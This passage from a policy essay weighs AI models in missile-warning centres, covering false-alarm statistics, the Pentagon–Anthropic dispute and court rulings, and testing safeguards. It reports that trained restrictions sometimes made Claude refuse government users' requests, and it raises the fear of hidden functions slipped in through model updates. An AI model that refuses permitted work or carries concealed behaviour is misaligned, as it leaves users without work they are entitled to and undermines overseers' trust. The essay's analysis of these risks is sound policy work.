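|---|---|---|
| The satellite alarm alone | 1 in 780,000 | 1 in 300 |
| The model accepts the alarm | 1 in 79,000 | 1 in 31 |
| An independent sensor agrees | 1 in 790 | 3 in 4 |
| The model rejects the alarm | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 27,000 |

In a calm year, treating the model as a second sensor would be the same hundredfold mistake as trusting a second display on a shared computer. On these figures, officers should give the model little weight when it confirms an attack, but a lot when it rejects one, because it would seldom reject a real attack.

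The figure of 99 in 100 is the weak point, because engineers would have to estimate it from missile tests and simulations, and an enemy would try to make an attack look like something the model rejects.

### The case for filtering false alarms

Even so, helping officers reject false alarms is a good reason to use AI in missile warning. Agahi suggests that a model could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier missiles and look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. Officers could then spend their few minutes on the alarms most likely to be real.

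Ordinary software was enough to catch the kind of error behind some of the famous false alarms, such as the one NORAD's chip produced. AI would be more useful for a case like Petrov's, where nobody had written a rule for the reflection. A model might have flagged it as unlike any earlier launch. But a mass attack would also be unlike any earlier launch, so an unusual pattern does not by itself show that an alarm is false.

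A model may also identify a missile correctly without establishing whether it is a threat. Agahi points out that the threat assessment depends on political and military context, which the Russian radar operators of 1995 also lacked.

If a model assembled the evidence in 30 seconds and the duty officers checked it in another minute, they would use only half of their three minutes, and the president could have eight and a half minutes to decide instead of seven. Cutting the software's delay from five seconds to two would hardly matter to the president, though it might help a Patriot crew.

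The president gets those extra minutes only if the procedure reserves them for thinking. Otherwise, commanders could use them to act sooner. Agahi reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, AI greatly reduced the time the US military needed to choose targets. Agahi cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

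The safest way to use a filter is to let it mark an alarm as doubtful and show why, without removing the alarm from the screen. Officers would save less time because they would still have to look at every alarm, but one mistake by the model could not hide an attack.

### The telephone call that Anthropic denies offering

Officers who cannot interpret a model's output might want to ask the company that made it. A version of that idea became part of a bitter dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026.

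Anthropic's terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to replace those limits with permission for "all lawful uses". During the negotiations, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a missile attack on the United States. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported the exchange, though accounts of it differ.

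| Account | Date | Scenario | Anthropic's alleged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People familiar with the administration, in Albergotti's report | Early December 2025 | Hypersonic missiles | The Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack |
| A defence official, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | January 2026 | An intercontinental missile | The military could call and the company would work it out |
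| Michael's declaration to the California court | 4 December 2025 | None in the passage the court quotes | The Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to a limit |

Anthropic called the story "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every version of the contract Anthropic proposed would have allowed Claude to support missile defence. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an explicit exception for this.

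Michael's declaration is the most formal account and supports the December date, but he was a party to the dispute and made it more than three months later. The California court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its limits on use. The two sides may also have been describing different things. Amodei may have suggested a call for cases the contract did not foresee, while the company's drafts already permitted missile defence.

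If the military must call the company for permission, an unanswered telephone could stop a defence against incoming missiles. Michael was right to reject such an arrangement if Anthropic proposed it. An engineer who only gives advice might warn that the model's current version often mistakes decoys for warheads, but the commander would remain free to ignore the warning.

The California court describes the limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model. An officer who skipped the call might have broken the contract, but the model would have kept working.

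### Who may limit what a model does

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier should not be able to second-guess them. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without a person and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Retired general Jack Shanahan, who had run the Pentagon's Maven project on AI and drone footage, called the limits reasonable. *Former General sees Pentagon painting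 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (Matt O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as writing that language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

The people who built a model may be the first to know that it is unsuitable for a task, and a lawful use can still be technically unsafe. But a company that answers to its owners is poorly placed to decide which weapons a country may use. A design authority inside government could listen to the company's engineers and impose the same technical limit without giving the company a veto. Albergotti also cites an argument from the legal site Lawfare that Congress should set the rules, rather than leave them to negotiations between a defence secretary and a chief executive.

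The negotiations failed when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. In March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two laws have since led to opposite rulings.

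The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company did not meet the first law's definition of a risk. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the second law by two votes to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its public statements. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

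The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar other federal agencies from using it, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing.

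In its ruling, the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court gave a milder account of one case, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On either account, a model can fail by refusing a task as well as by giving a wrong answer, and if it refused during an alarm at a warning centre, the officers would lose time they could not get back.

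### Company engineers on call

Anthropic's engineers would have had trouble helping with an alarm even if relations had been good. They cannot see the military's prompts, and they cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. These limits protect the military from interference, one of the Pentagon's early fears. They also mean an engineer on the telephone would know only what the officer read out.

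Secrecy is less of an obstacle because a company can have staff who are allowed to discuss classified work. The Pentagon, for example, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. But even cleared engineers could not explain most individual outputs within eight minutes. They could more usefully say which kinds of input this version of the model handles badly and whether other users have reported the same mistake. They could list most of this before an alarm, as Jack Garman did for Apollo 11.

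Engineers also need to feel free to admit when their product is wrong. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures against Anthropic could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. The appeals court did not think the company's speech had caused its exclusion. Engineers elsewhere may still conclude that discussing a model's limits is bad for business, and any company hoping to renew a contract already has a reason to play down its product's faults.

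The dispute also showed how quickly access to a supplier can end. Within days of Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Claude. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems. A warning centre that depended on such a model would lose both the model and its designers' help, as a nuclear plant loses its responsible designer's help when that designer goes bankrupt.

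Replacing the supplier does not settle what role the designers should have. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. In a leaked memo that the California court describes, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival, so the remark is poor evidence of how well the layer works. It would matter to a duty officer who could change such a layer during an alarm. If only the company's staff could, the military would depend on them in an emergency, and if nobody could, a wrongly blocked request would stay blocked.

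### Safeguards before adoption

Keeping the raw data visible is the simplest safeguard and probably the most valuable. Officers cannot study live video and radar returns in three minutes, so the display should show whether each sensor has detected a launch, detected nothing or stopped working. This information must reach the screen without passing through the model.

Independent evaluators could test a model much faster than a centre can test its crews. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 varied cases without a mistake, which a computer might run in a day. The evaluators should keep some cases secret from the company so that it cannot train the model on them. Tests can still miss a problem that appears only in rare conditions. According to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, Anthropic told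 the appeals court that the Pentagon's remaining fear was hidden limits that its testing might not catch. The California court observed that many other suppliers could also hide unwanted functions in an update.

To diagnose the model themselves, government staff also need a copy of the exact version in service, records of its inputs, and the legal right to run experiments on it. The Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI in August 2025, but Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflicted strategy. Without those rights, the warning engineer in the earlier staffing plan could declare the model unreliable but could not find out what had gone wrong. To be useful, the staff would need to find which input had caused a wrong output and decide whether to withdraw the model, but they would not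 have to explain every output.

A fallback without AI covers the widest range of failures, including a refusal by the model, a bad update and a dispute with the supplier. It works only if crews practise with it. If one of each crew's two monthly surprise drills were run with the model switched off, every crew would get 12 rehearsals a year. The centre would also have to maintain the older displays and procedures, which a budget office may see as paying twice for the same job.

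A risk assessment should compare the whole system with and without AI before anyone installs the AI. In the earlier example, there are three false alarms a year and officers miss 1 in 100, so a false alarm gets past them about once in 33 years. Suppose an AI model filters out nine tenths of those false alarms but adds a new one every two years. Because the model learned from realistic simulations, the false alarms it adds look convincing, and officers miss 1 in 10.

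| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms from the old sources, per year | 3 | 0.3 |
| False alarms from the model, per year | 0 | 0.5 |
| False warnings that get past the officers | One in 33 years | One in 19 years |

Total false alarms fall by almost three quarters, yet more false warnings reach the president. The model would pass an assessment that left out the officers, but a fail-safe review that tested them together could catch the problem. The centre would need to repeat the test with every new model, because the officers' skill at spotting the old model's errors might not carry over.
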